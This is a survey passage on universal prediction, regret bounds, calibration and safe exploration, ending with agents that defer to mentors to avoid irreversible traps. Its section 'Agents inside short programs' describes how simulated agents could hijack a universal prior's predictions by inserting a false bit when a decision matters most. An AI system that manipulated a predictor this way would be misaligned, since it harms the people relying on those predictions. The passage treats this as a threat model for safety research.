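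Neth grants, for the sake of argument, that convergence in the limit has some value. That may be generous, because M_V makes its thousand errors before any convergence begins. A predictor can still be useful without being universal. Leshem's computable superpredictor, for example, has a guarantee against every predictor in its list. But Neth's argument does rule out a prior that anyone can use and that assumes nothing beyond computability.

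### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

In 1997, Solomonoff proposed his method as a "gold standard" for induction, and Rathmanner and Hutter defend that view. Sterkenburg disagrees, and also rejects their argument that the method justifies Occam's razor.

The extra weight on short programs comes from using a fair coin to supply the computer's input. If the coin instead gives a 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 1s has a weight of about 0.35 and a program of ten 0s has a weight of one in ten billion, although both have the same length. Yet Sterkenburg proved that, across all suitable universal computers, the biased coin yields exactly the same set of universal priors as the fair one. The same prior can therefore look like a preference for short programs in one description and not in another.

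The proof that the mixture learns every computable source uses only dominance, which requires some positive weight on every hypothesis. Sterkenburg concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. The sizes of the weights affect how many errors the mixture makes before it learns the source, but they also depend on the choice of computer.

Every prior favours strings with short descriptions in some language. If each string is given a codeword of length about log₂(1/probability), the most probable strings have the shortest codewords. In this sense, the prior that assigns high probability to emeralds turning blue is also a simplicity prior.

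Sterkenburg points out that every computable method approximates Solomonoff's, the proposed gold standard, for some universal computer and some limit on running time. The advice to approximate this ideal therefore rules out no computable method. It also gives no reason to prefer one approximation over another in the short run, and every approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. He thinks researchers would do better to study the inductive bias of their methods.

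### Using everything already known

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning and replace it with accessibility, an idea they take from Schurz (a later section covers his own argument). The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a command line and an internet connection can fetch it with a short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. A good predictor should do nearly as well as any accessible method, but it need not match an inaccessible one, such as a method that happens to contain next year's sports results.

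Formally, they give the universal computer access to a string q, which holds all the information the predictor already has. One can think of q as a snapshot of a computer's storage and the World Wide Web. M^q is the universal prior for a computer whose programs can look things up in q.

Storing more does not always add knowledge. Borges imagined a library that holds every possible 410-page book, but directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book.

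Now take a rival predictor with code p. Let M^(p,q) be the universal prior with access to both p and q, and define

I(p : x) = log₂(M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)).

This is the number of bits of log loss that the universal predictor would save on the data x if it could also read the rival's code. Theorem 3 of Ebtekar and colleagues then states that for every p, q and x,

log loss of M^q − log loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + a constant.

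The constant depends only on the fixed reference computer. The proof has three steps:

1. A universal predictor that can read p can run the rival's code, so its log loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant.
2. Letting it read q as well raises its loss by at most a constant, because it can ignore q.
3. The rival can therefore beat the predictor that reads both p and q by no more than a constant. The gap between that predictor and M^q is I(p : x) by definition.

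Suppose the data are the results of 1,000 coin tosses and the rival's code contains them all. The rival loses nothing and M^q loses about 1,000 bits, but I(p : x) is also about 1,000. Now suppose another rival's code contains a million random bits unrelated to the data. A bound based on code length would allow this rival to beat M^q by a million bits, whereas I(p : x) is close to zero.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of I, so its importance depends on whether anyone can write code with a high I. A second theorem limits how high I is likely to be. If a program of r bits writes the rival's code, using q and random numbers, then the average of I(p : x) is at most r plus a constant, and the probability of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is at most about one in a million. This is because M^q already gives a weight of about 2^(−r) to running the same program and using the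 predictor it writes. Ebtekar and colleagues add the assumption that engineers are physical systems that a program could simulate. If so, whatever predictor they write comes from a little new code, chance and information already in q.

Their approach removes much of the dependence on language. If q contains a compiler for some other computer, a program needs only the compiler's address, which may be far shorter than the compiler. But the reference computer still matters. If it were V, even the instruction to look something up in q would have to start with a thousand 0s, and the constant in Theorem 3 would be about 1,000. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend a reference computer that everyone can agree on and that makes the constants small. This still requires judging which computers are natural, but that is a much more modest judgement than choosing a prior for all of science.

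Storing past data in q also gives different predictions from treating the data as the start of the sequence. If the sequence starts with a long run of 0s, M's probability for a 1 approaches zero as the run grows, because M's total loss over the whole run can exceed that of the predictor "always 0" by at most a constant. If the run is stored in q and prediction starts afresh, the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed positive number, however long the run. The predictor's loss is then compared with that of other predictors only from the next bit on. Restarting gives a separate bound for each episode, but the bound on total regret grows with the number of episodes.

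Theorem 3 does not guarantee accurate predictions. If the data have no pattern that anyone could find from q, M^q predicts badly, and so does every other predictor available to us. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the world might have no structure. They treat the theorem as an answer to the no-free-lunch results because it is about the predictors available to us, not the data.

The guarantee also holds only for log loss. Putnam's construction, applied to M^q, produces a sequence on which guessing the more probable bit is wrong every time. The better of "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time on this sequence, although neither rule contains any information about it. Ebtekar and colleagues consider the sequence unnatural, because no program with access to q can generate it, and leave a bound for other kinds of loss to future work. No one can compute M^q, so Neth's complaint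 about usefulness remains. Ebtekar and colleagues offer M^q as a benchmark, because a classifier that makes mistakes M^q would also make needs more information rather than a better algorithm.

### Agents inside short programs

Another objection concerns what the short programs in the mixture do. Some of them simulate entire worlds, and M takes no account of how long a program runs. In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that agents in those worlds might take control of the mixture's predictions. Later writers developed the argument under the slogan that the Solomonoff prior is "malign". It runs roughly as follows:

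1. A simple rule, such as one for updating the cells of a grid, might produce intelligent life if it runs for long enough. The program for it can be very short.
2. The inhabitants might work out that people elsewhere use a universal prior for important decisions, and that programs simulating their own world contribute to it.
3. Some of these programs print whatever happens at an easily described place in that world. The inhabitants could arrange for the data those people are seeing to appear there, followed by a false continuation at a moment that matters.
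4. An honest program has to describe the real world and also pick out the one place in it, such as a particular camera, where the data arise. The inhabitants can choose which data to copy by reasoning about which decisions are important, so their program might be shorter.

Suppose the correct program is 1,000 bits long and the manipulators' program is 990 bits long. As long as both predict correctly, the manipulators' program has 1,024 times as much weight. When the manipulators first insert a false bit, the mixture assigns the true bit a probability of about one in a thousand.

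The bound on total errors still holds. The false bit eliminates the manipulators' program, and if the honest program is 1,000 bits long, all such programs together can cause at most 1,000 errors. But the bound does not limit the damage those errors do, because the manipulators can wait for the prediction that matters most.

A second reply disputes the fourth step. Nobody has calculated the two lengths, and the comparison depends on which universal computer is used. The inhabitants can't compute M either, so they have to guess which data are worth copying and spread their influence over many possibilities. Access to a rich store of information should also shorten the honest program, since q would already contain much of what is needed to locate the camera. However, the same information might also help the manipulators' program.

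Others accept the argument for M but doubt that it matters for any predictor that someone could build. Simulating the history of a civilization for each prediction takes enormous computing time, so a prior that penalizes slow programs would give these worlds very little weight. One could also deny that M is wrong. If most of the weight is on programs in which simulators produce the data, then M in effect assigns a high probability to its user living in a simulation, and someone who finds this absurd has a reason to choose a different prior.

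## An opponent who picks each outcome

The log-loss bounds in the last two sections hold even if an adversary picks the data, but they don't limit how often the predictor's best guess is wrong. The theory of prediction with expert advice does limit wrong guesses. In each round, a learner sees the predictions of N advisers and makes its own. It then sees the outcome, which an opponent may have picked to make it fail. The learner's regret is the number of errors it makes minus the number made by the adviser who turned out to make the fewest. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) studied regret without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise.

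If the learner knew that one adviser never errs, it could follow the majority of the advisers that have not yet erred. Each of its errors would eliminate at least half of them, so it would make at most log₂ N errors, or three with ten advisers. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) starts from this case. If every adviser errs sometimes, this method eventually eliminates them all, so the learner has to reduce its trust in them gradually.

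### Exponential weights

The standard algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each adviser a weight of 1 and choose a learning rate η above zero.
2. In each round, pick an adviser at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copy its prediction.
3. After seeing the outcome, multiply the weight of every adviser that was wrong by e^(−η), and go back to step 2.

Suppose three advisers, A, B and C, each predict rain or dry weather, and η = ln 2, so each error halves an adviser's weight.

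| Day | Weights of A, B, C | Advisers predicting rain | Learner's chance of predicting rain | Weather | Learner's chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | A, B | 0.67 | dry | 0.67 |
| 2 | ½, ½, 1 | A | 0.25 | rain | 0.75 |
| 3 | ½, ¼, ½ | A | 0.40 | rain | 0.60 |
| 4 | ½, ⅛, ¼ | A, B | 0.71 | rain | 0.29 |

The learner makes 2.30 errors on average. A makes one error and the others make three each, so the learner's expected regret is 1.30. A now has two thirds of the weight.

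For every sequence of outcomes and advice over T rounds,

expected errors of the learner ≤ errors of the best adviser + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove this by following the total weight:

1. The total starts at N. At the end it is at least the best adviser's own weight, e^(−η × errors of the best adviser).
2. The learner's chance of an error in a round equals the share of the weight on advisers who are wrong. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the logarithm of the total weight therefore falls by at least η × (chance of an error) − η²/8 in that round.
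3. Adding these falls over all rounds, and comparing the sum with the limits in step 1, gives the bound.

A small η makes the learner slow to find good advisers, which increases the first of the two extra terms. A large η makes it overreact to luck, which increases the other. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

With 10 advisers and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043, and the learner makes, on average, at most about 107 more errors than the best adviser. If the best adviser makes 2,000 errors, the learner makes at most about 2,107 on average. With a million advisers, the bound on extra errors rises to only about 263.

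These are averages over the learner's random choices. In the ten-adviser example, the learner's actual regret is at most 259 with probability 99%. A learner that doesn't know T in advance can lower η as it goes. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games"* (2010) proves a regret bound of √(T ln N) for this version, which is about 152 errors in the example.

No algorithm can do much better, for the same reason as with Leshem's superpredictor. If ten advisers guess at random on 10,000 fair coin tosses, the luckiest makes on average about 77 fewer errors than any learner. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that even the constant in the bound cannot be improved for large N and T.

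### Why the learner has to randomize

Suppose two advisers always disagree and the learner is deterministic. An opponent who knows the learner's rule can make it wrong in every round, as in Putnam's construction. Over T rounds the learner makes T errors. The two advisers make T errors between them, so the better one makes at most T/2, and the learner's regret is at least T/2. This rules out the natural method of following whichever adviser has made the fewest errors so far. In the 1950s James Hannan repaired that method by adding random noise to each adviser's error total before choosing the lowest. If the noise is uniform between 0 and √(TN), the expected regret is at most 2√(TN), or about 632 in the ten-adviser example.

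Randomizing helps only because the opponent must commit to an outcome before the learner makes its random choice. The opponent may know the algorithm, every past choice and the current probabilities. If it also saw the current choice, it could still make the learner wrong every time.

A forecaster that may announce a probability can avoid randomizing. Suppose its loss is the distance between its forecast and the outcome, so that forecasting a 0.7 chance of rain means a loss of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. Announcing the weighted average of the advisers' predictions then gives the same bound as randomizing.

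### Seeing only the chosen action's result

A doctor who chooses a treatment sees how that treatment works, but not how the others would have worked. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". The algorithm EXP3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published in 2002, adapts exponential weights to it. Each action has a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner estimates the losses it can't see:

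1. Pick an action at random, with probabilities based on the weights.
2. Divide the chosen action's loss by the probability of choosing it. Use the result as the estimate for that action, and use 0 for all others.
3. Update the weights as if the estimates were the true losses.

The estimates are right on average. If an action has a loss of 1 and the learner picks it with probability 0.1, its estimate is 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. But the estimates vary a lot, so the learner needs more rounds to find the good actions. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives a regret bound of √(7Tk ln k) for k actions and T rounds. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 1,270, nearly twelve times the bound for a learner that sees every result. Later algorithms reduced the regret to a multiple of √(kT), the best possible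 rate.

### Forecasters who pass without knowledge

Someone who forecasts probabilities can also be judged without any advisers. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and similarly for every other forecast. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, measure the total calibration error by adding up, over all forecast values p,

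|number of rainy days with forecast p − p × number of days with forecast p|.

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a Bayesian forecaster's own prior gives probability 1 to the forecaster being calibrated. In 1985 David Oakes proved that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence, and Dawid gave a simple example in which it rains on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50%. The total calibration error over T days is then at least T/2. So for every deterministic Bayesian forecaster who is certain of being calibrated, there is a sequence on which the forecaster is not calibrated.

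Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a randomized forecaster can be calibrated against any opponent who picks each day's weather without seeing that day's forecast. Its expected error grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the error per day goes to zero. Sergiu Hart found a short proof:

1. Allow only forecasts in whole percentages.
2. Suppose the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, which may be random. It can then calculate the real chance of rain each day and round it. Over a million days, rounding adds at most 5,000 to the calibration error, and chance variation in the weather adds at most about 5,025 on average. Together they come to about 0.01 per day.
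3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, if the forecaster has a reply this good to every random strategy of the opponent, it also has a single random strategy that does as well against all of them.

Over longer periods, a finer set of forecasts makes the daily error as small as we like. The minimax theorem reverses the order of the quantifiers, so that having a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies implies having one strategy that is good against them all. This reversal failed in the two-button game, where success had to be certain. It works here because both players may randomize and the score is an average.

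The exponent ⅔ was the best known for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues reduced it slightly in 2025. In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit value, about 0.66294, and *Efficient Sequential Calibration* (2026) gives an efficient forecaster that also achieves an exponent below ⅔. The best possible exponent is still unknown. For smooth calibration, a less strict measure that treats nearly equal forecasts alike, *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that the best possible error is proportional to √T.

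Foster and Vohra's forecaster doesn't need to know any meteorology. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended their result to any test that ends by a fixed day and uses only the forecasts made and the weather that followed. Suppose that anyone who announces the true probabilities would pass the test with probability at least 95%, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing about the weather can randomize forecasts to pass with probability at least 95%, whatever weather follows. The proof again uses the minimax theorem, with the chance of passing as the score.

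If one policy can meet a criterion in every environment, meeting that criterion is no evidence that an agent knows which environment it is in. In a town where it rains every other day, someone who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is someone who correctly says 100% or 0% each day. We can tell them apart by comparing their losses, because a forecaster who doesn't know the weather in advance can't generally match the loss of one who does.

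Calibration is still useful, because someone who acts on calibrated forecasts can't gain by consistently treating "70%" as some other number. Sandroni's result also has limits. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni later constructed a test that a forecaster without knowledge cannot be sure of passing, but it requires the forecaster to state a complete theory in advance, and it needs endless data.

### Schurz's answer to Hume

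Regret bounds hold for every sequence, including ones in which the course of nature changes, so they don't depend on the Uniformity Principle. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses them to argue for induction in two steps:

1. Meta-induction means weighting all accessible methods of prediction by their past success. In the long run, this does at least as well as the best of those methods. The claim is a theorem, so it needs no support from experience.
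2. Scientific induction has so far predicted better than its rivals, such as clairvoyance. Meta-induction therefore recommends relying on science for now.

The second step appeals to experience, but Schurz argues that this isn't circular, because the first step has already justified learning from past success. He doesn't claim that science will continue to succeed, and meta-induction fails if every accessible method fails.

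Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, objects that his theorems apply to meta-induction too. Its next prediction is wrong half the time when averaged over all sequences of bits, as is every other method's. He adds that for any such method, there is some prior under which it does worse than chance while the opposite method does better.

The theorems are compatible because they compare methods in different ways. Suppose a learner uses exponential weights for 10,000 rounds with two advisers, "always 0" and "always 1". Averaged over all binary sequences, the learner and "always 0" each make 5,000 errors. But on every sequence, the learner's expected number of errors is at most 59 higher than that of "always 0". On the sequence 111…, "always 0" makes at least 9,941 more errors than the learner's expected number.

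Wolpert accepts that such head-to-head advantages are real "free lunches" but denies that they are a reason to prefer the learner. In standard Bayesian decision theory, only the expected loss under one's own prior matters, and someone with a uniform prior expects 5,000 errors from either method.

Schurz rejects the uniform prior over sequences in favor of one in which every frequency of 1s is equally likely. After ten 1s in a row, his prior gives another 1 a probability of 11/12, while the uniform prior still gives it ½. Wolpert responds that statistical physics, which thousands of experiments support, starts from equal weights on all arrangements. But this is an argument from past success, which someone who takes Hume's problem seriously won't accept.

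Schurz's first step is more persuasive when no prior is assumed, because someone who has no idea which sequences are likely can still prefer a method that never falls far behind any accessible alternative. He had already argued in a 2017 article that the no-free-lunch theorems do not conflict with this kind of optimality.

According to Sterkenburg, the argument supports only sticking with induction for now, and only if induction has a better record than its rivals. Wolpert points out that scientists compare a few theories and rarely switch between them, whereas the algorithms in these theorems adjust their weights after every observation. The guarantee also depends on the set of advisers and, if the set is infinite, on the starting weights chosen for them.

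### Opponents who react

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that exponential weights keep the same regret bound even if the opponent reacts to the learner's past choices, but the bound then means something different. Arora and colleagues point out that ordinary regret compares the learner with someone who plays a different action while the opponent keeps reacting to the learner's original actions, which nobody could actually do.

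The comparison can be misleading in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting earns more in that round whatever the other player does. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. Two players who follow tit-for-tat cooperate first and then copy each other's last move, so they earn 0.6 each per round. But their ordinary regret grows with every round, because constant defection would have earned more against the same series of cooperative moves. Two players who keep their ordinary regret low end up defecting almost all the time and earn about 0.2 each per round.

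A learner can also achieve low regret by making the alternatives look bad. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent who responds to one action by giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps choosing this action loses almost every round, yet its regret stays constant because every other action would have lost in those rounds too.

They propose a different measure, policy regret:

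expected loss of the learner − lowest total loss of any single action, if the learner had played it from the start and the opponent had reacted to that.

Against tit-for-tat, constant defection would earn a high payoff once and 0.2 in every later round, so a player who always cooperates has no policy regret over a long game. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that in some settings, any sequence of actions with low policy regret has high external regret, and vice versa.

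No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent, because an opponent may punish a single opening action forever. Arora and colleagues therefore assume that the opponent's memory is limited, so that the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Their method adapts any bandit algorithm with a suitable regret bound:

1. Divide the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
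2. Let the algorithm choose one action per batch, and play that action throughout the batch.
3. Give the algorithm the average loss of the batch, as if the batch were a single round.

After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the current action, so the losses are the same as if the learner had played that action from the start. If R(J) is the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds, then

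policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret over the batches, and the second is the regret added by the rounds that earlier actions can still affect. With EXP3 and the best batch length, the bound grows as T^(2/3). For two actions, a million rounds and a memory of one round, the best batch length is about 74 rounds and the bound is about 40,400, compared with about 3,100 for EXP3's bound on ordinary regret.

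Arora and colleagues did not know whether this growth was necessary. An opponent who penalizes the learner for changing its action needs to remember only one previous round. In *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013), Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir showed that such penalties can force regret of order T^(2/3) on a learner that sees only its own losses. In their construction, the losses of two actions rise and fall together at random, with a small constant gap between them, so the learner can compare the actions only by switching. Over a million rounds, a gap of 0.01 takes about 10,000 switches to detect. A learner that switches that often incurs about 10,000 in penalties, and one that switches far less can't reliably find the better action and loses a comparable amount.

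Their proof required losses that could drift over a growing range. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved nearly the same limit for losses between 0 and 1. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found that for a fixed number of actions, the best possible regret, including fees, is proportional to (T/log T)^(2/3). Playing one action throughout each batch is therefore slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within a batch and gives the most weight to losses observed just before and after a switch, when the actions are easiest to compare.

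Policy regret still compares the learner only with single actions. Liu and colleagues compare the learner with strategies that react to the history, such as tit-for-tat. They prove that regret per round cannot always go to zero unless these strategies change slowly over time and both the strategies and the opponents have imperfect memories. Even a memory of one round can be too much, because a player can preserve information about an early event by repeating a telltale action in every round. Memory is limited enough if the influence of past events shrinks exponentially, though the general algorithm for this case requires solving optimization problems that may be intractable.

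Faster learning is possible if the opponent's reactions follow a fixed and fairly smooth rule. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) studies games in which the learner sees only part of the situation and the opponent responds to the learner's last m policies. Small changes in those policies produce only small changes in the response, so the learner can estimate the opponent's rule from experience. Its policy regret then grows as √T, the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

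## A choice that cannot be undone

The bounds on policy regret in the last section require the opponent to have limited memory, so that the effects of a bad action eventually wear off. But some mistakes have permanent effects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. An agent that learns by trial and error may ruin its prospects before it has learned anything.

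### Two doors

An agent must open one of two doors and cannot go back afterward. One door leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0, at every step forever. Nothing the agent observes beforehand indicates which door is which. In environment L the left door leads to the reward of 1, and in environment R the right door does.

This is the single-press game with permanent consequences. As in that game, no policy does well in both environments. The best an agent can guarantee is an average of ½ per step, which it gets by tossing a fair coin. Over a million steps, every policy therefore has an expected regret of at least 500,000 in one of the two environments.

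This limit does not depend on computability. An agent with unlimited computing power would still have to guess, because it gets its first informative observation only after choosing. L and R are also about as simple as environments can be, whereas Putnam's construction needs a sequence about as complicated as the predictor it defeats.

A safe alternative helps only a little. If the agent can also stay outside and earn 0.6 per step, it can guarantee 0.6 instead of 0.5. But if it stays outside, its regret still grows by 0.4 per step in both environments, because an agent that knew the right door would earn 1.

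The room without rewards is a trap. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses an equivalent pair of environments to show that no algorithm can guarantee low regret where traps are possible without some further advantage.

### Optimal from here on

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard, which ignores the damage an agent has already done. As described earlier, the strong form requires the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best possible to go to zero, while the weak form requires this only of the gap's average over time. Under geometric discounting, with a factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is

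(1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1 if the rewards are.

Both forms compare the agent with policies that start from its present situation. Once the agent has opened the wrong door, every policy earns 0, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. In the two-door case, every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could enter an inescapable "hell" and still meet their definitions, which they consider unavoidable for learning in environments that contain traps.

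Even this standard is hard to meet if the class contains all deterministic computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter's proof against the strong form uses two actions, "up", which earns ½, and "down", which earns 0. With γ = 0.99, the next 28 steps carry about a quarter of the total weight:

1. A strongly optimal agent must at some point stop playing down 28 times in a row, because its value at the start of each such run is at most 0.38 and the best possible is 0.5.
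2. Take a second environment that is identical up to that point. From then on, 28 downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further down.
3. The agent never plays such a run again, so it never discovers the difference. Its value stays at or below 0.5, while always playing down has a value of about 0.75.

This proof works only for agents that never randomize, because it requires a definite last run of exploration. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t has no last run. With probability 1 it explores infinitely often, even though its chance of exploring at step t approaches zero as t grows.

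In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used this advantage to build an agent that achieves the strong form in all computable environments, including random ones. Their agent, Inq, considers expeditions of every length and is more likely to follow one if it expects to learn more from it. Its prior contains finite uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring goes to zero. The proof requires that the agent not become more and more farsighted as it ages. Inq weights environments by their Kolmogorov complexity, so no program can run it exactly.

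Lattimore and Hutter's agent achieves the weak form in all deterministic computable environments, under geometric discounting. It works through a numbered list of environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step k, with probability 1/k, it also starts a burst of about log k random actions. These bursts take up about a hundred of the first million steps. But if the current model is losing the agent a lot of reward, some burst will eventually consist, by chance, of the actions that expose the error.

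This agent isn't computable either, because no program can always find the first environment that fits. No deterministic program can achieve even the weak form, since each one fails in an environment that rewards only the actions it would not take.

The weak form also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent that has run for 1,000 steps gives as much total weight to all rewards after step 2,000 as to those in the next 1,000 steps. To find out whether a long effort yields more reward, it has to explore for as long as it has already run. Repeating this takes up a fixed share of its time, so its average shortfall never goes to zero. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal with these weights.

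### What full exploration costs

An agent that must rule out every missed opportunity has to try dangerous things too. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They proved that if such an agent's value never approaches the maximum in the true environment (the "no heaven" assumption), then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent.

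If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated", so restricted that it no longer has any recurring opportunity to destroy itself. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take a plan that a program can carry out, and a recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries the plan in such situations only finitely often.
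2. Some other computable environment matches the true one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent would keep missing this opportunity, so it would not be strongly optimal in that environment. It must therefore try the plan infinitely often.
3. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving a thousand tries is about 1 in 23,000, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

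A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents when the opportunities recur at a steady rate. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have to test that idea, though he never did.

The theorem does not specify when the disaster would occur, and it could be very far off. The theorem also assumes that the agent does not rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent that simply maximizes expected reward under its prior may stop exploring altogether, as the next section explains for AIXI.

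### Environments that allow recovery

The most common way to restore a guarantee is to assume that the agent can always get back to every situation. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The diameter d of such a process is the number of steps it takes, on average, to get from one state to any other. Leike cites a result by Peter Auer and colleagues for processes with S states, A actions and a finite diameter. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret over t steps is at most

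d × S × √(A × t).

With 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, this is 4 million over 100 million steps, or 0.04 per step. If both rooms in the two-door case had a ten-step corridor back to the doors, an agent that opened the wrong door would lose little more than ten steps of reward. Without the corridors, the diameter is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Many other theorems assume instead that someone returns the agent to its starting point at regular intervals.

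The agent doesn't have to return to the same state if it can make up for its mistakes in some other way. In 2008 Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter studied this possibility for environments that may depend on the whole history. Roughly, they call an environment value-stable if, however bad the first k steps were, some policy can earn as much from then on as the best policy would have earned without the bad start, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k. They proved that for any countable class of such environments, there is a single policy whose average reward approaches the best possible in each. The two-door case violates the condition because the loss from one wrong step grows forever.

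Leike proved a related result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. The agent's expected future reward approaches the best possible from its present situation. If the environment also allows recovery from mistakes, the agent's regret per step goes to zero, so it does nearly as well as if it had known the environment from the start.

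Kosoy objects that these assumptions don't suit a spacecraft or a surgical robot unless its designers can train it in a reliable simulation. Some researchers instead give the agent prior knowledge, such as a policy known to be safe, and others let it ask for help.

### Asking an adviser who avoids traps

An adviser has to know something the agent doesn't. An adviser that is equally ignorant about the two doors opens the wrong one half the time. Kosoy's theorem requires that, in every state, the adviser never takes an action that reduces the best achievable long-run reward, and that it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some fixed minimum.

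In the two-door case, such an adviser always opens the good door, so asking once is enough. In general, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's habits, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and follow its optimal policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether the adviser might take that action according to every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe. If not, look for another action that passes this check or let the adviser act.
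3. After each step, update the probabilities and drop any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

The planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is the number of steps over which rewards matter. If it grows by a factor of 10,000, Kosoy's bound on regret per step falls by a factor of 10, while the number of requests for help grows by a factor of about 10. The share of decisions left to the adviser therefore goes to zero as the horizon grows.

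The adviser can be far from optimal. If no action is dangerous, an adviser who acts at random meets both conditions, and the agent will learn to do much better. However, the theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the agent must know its planning horizon in advance.

After their theorem about destruction, Cohen and colleagues present an agent called Mentee, which works in all computable environments but has a weaker guarantee. It explores only by letting a mentor act, more often when it expects to learn more. The probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero, and in the limit its expected future reward is at least as high as if the mentor took over. The proof requires only that the agent's prior give positive weight to the mentor's policy.

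The researchers tested Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid, where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee used the mentor's help on about 7% of its steps and earned more reward than the mentor. It also outperformed Inq and two other agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on a wrong model of its environment, and no theorem limits how likely this is.

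### Caution about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that risk with an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent lists the most probable models of its environment until their combined weight exceeds, say, 95%. It then finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. In the two-door case with equal weights, the agent considers both L and R. Either door is worth 0 in the worst case, so it asks its mentor. A less pessimistic agent that needed only 40% of the weight would consider a single model and open a door.

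This agent also asks the mentor when a random draw from its beliefs about the mentor and the environment suggests that the mentor would do much better. As with Mentee, the probability of asking goes to zero, and in the limit the agent's value is at least the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to 1 as we like, never be the first to cause it. Designers can use this result without being able to define the event, but they need a mentor who won't cause it. The theorem itself requires only that the mentor's policy belong to a countable set that the agent considers.

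Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar results from a simpler agent and also prove how quickly it learns. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's universal prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent expects high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over for that step.

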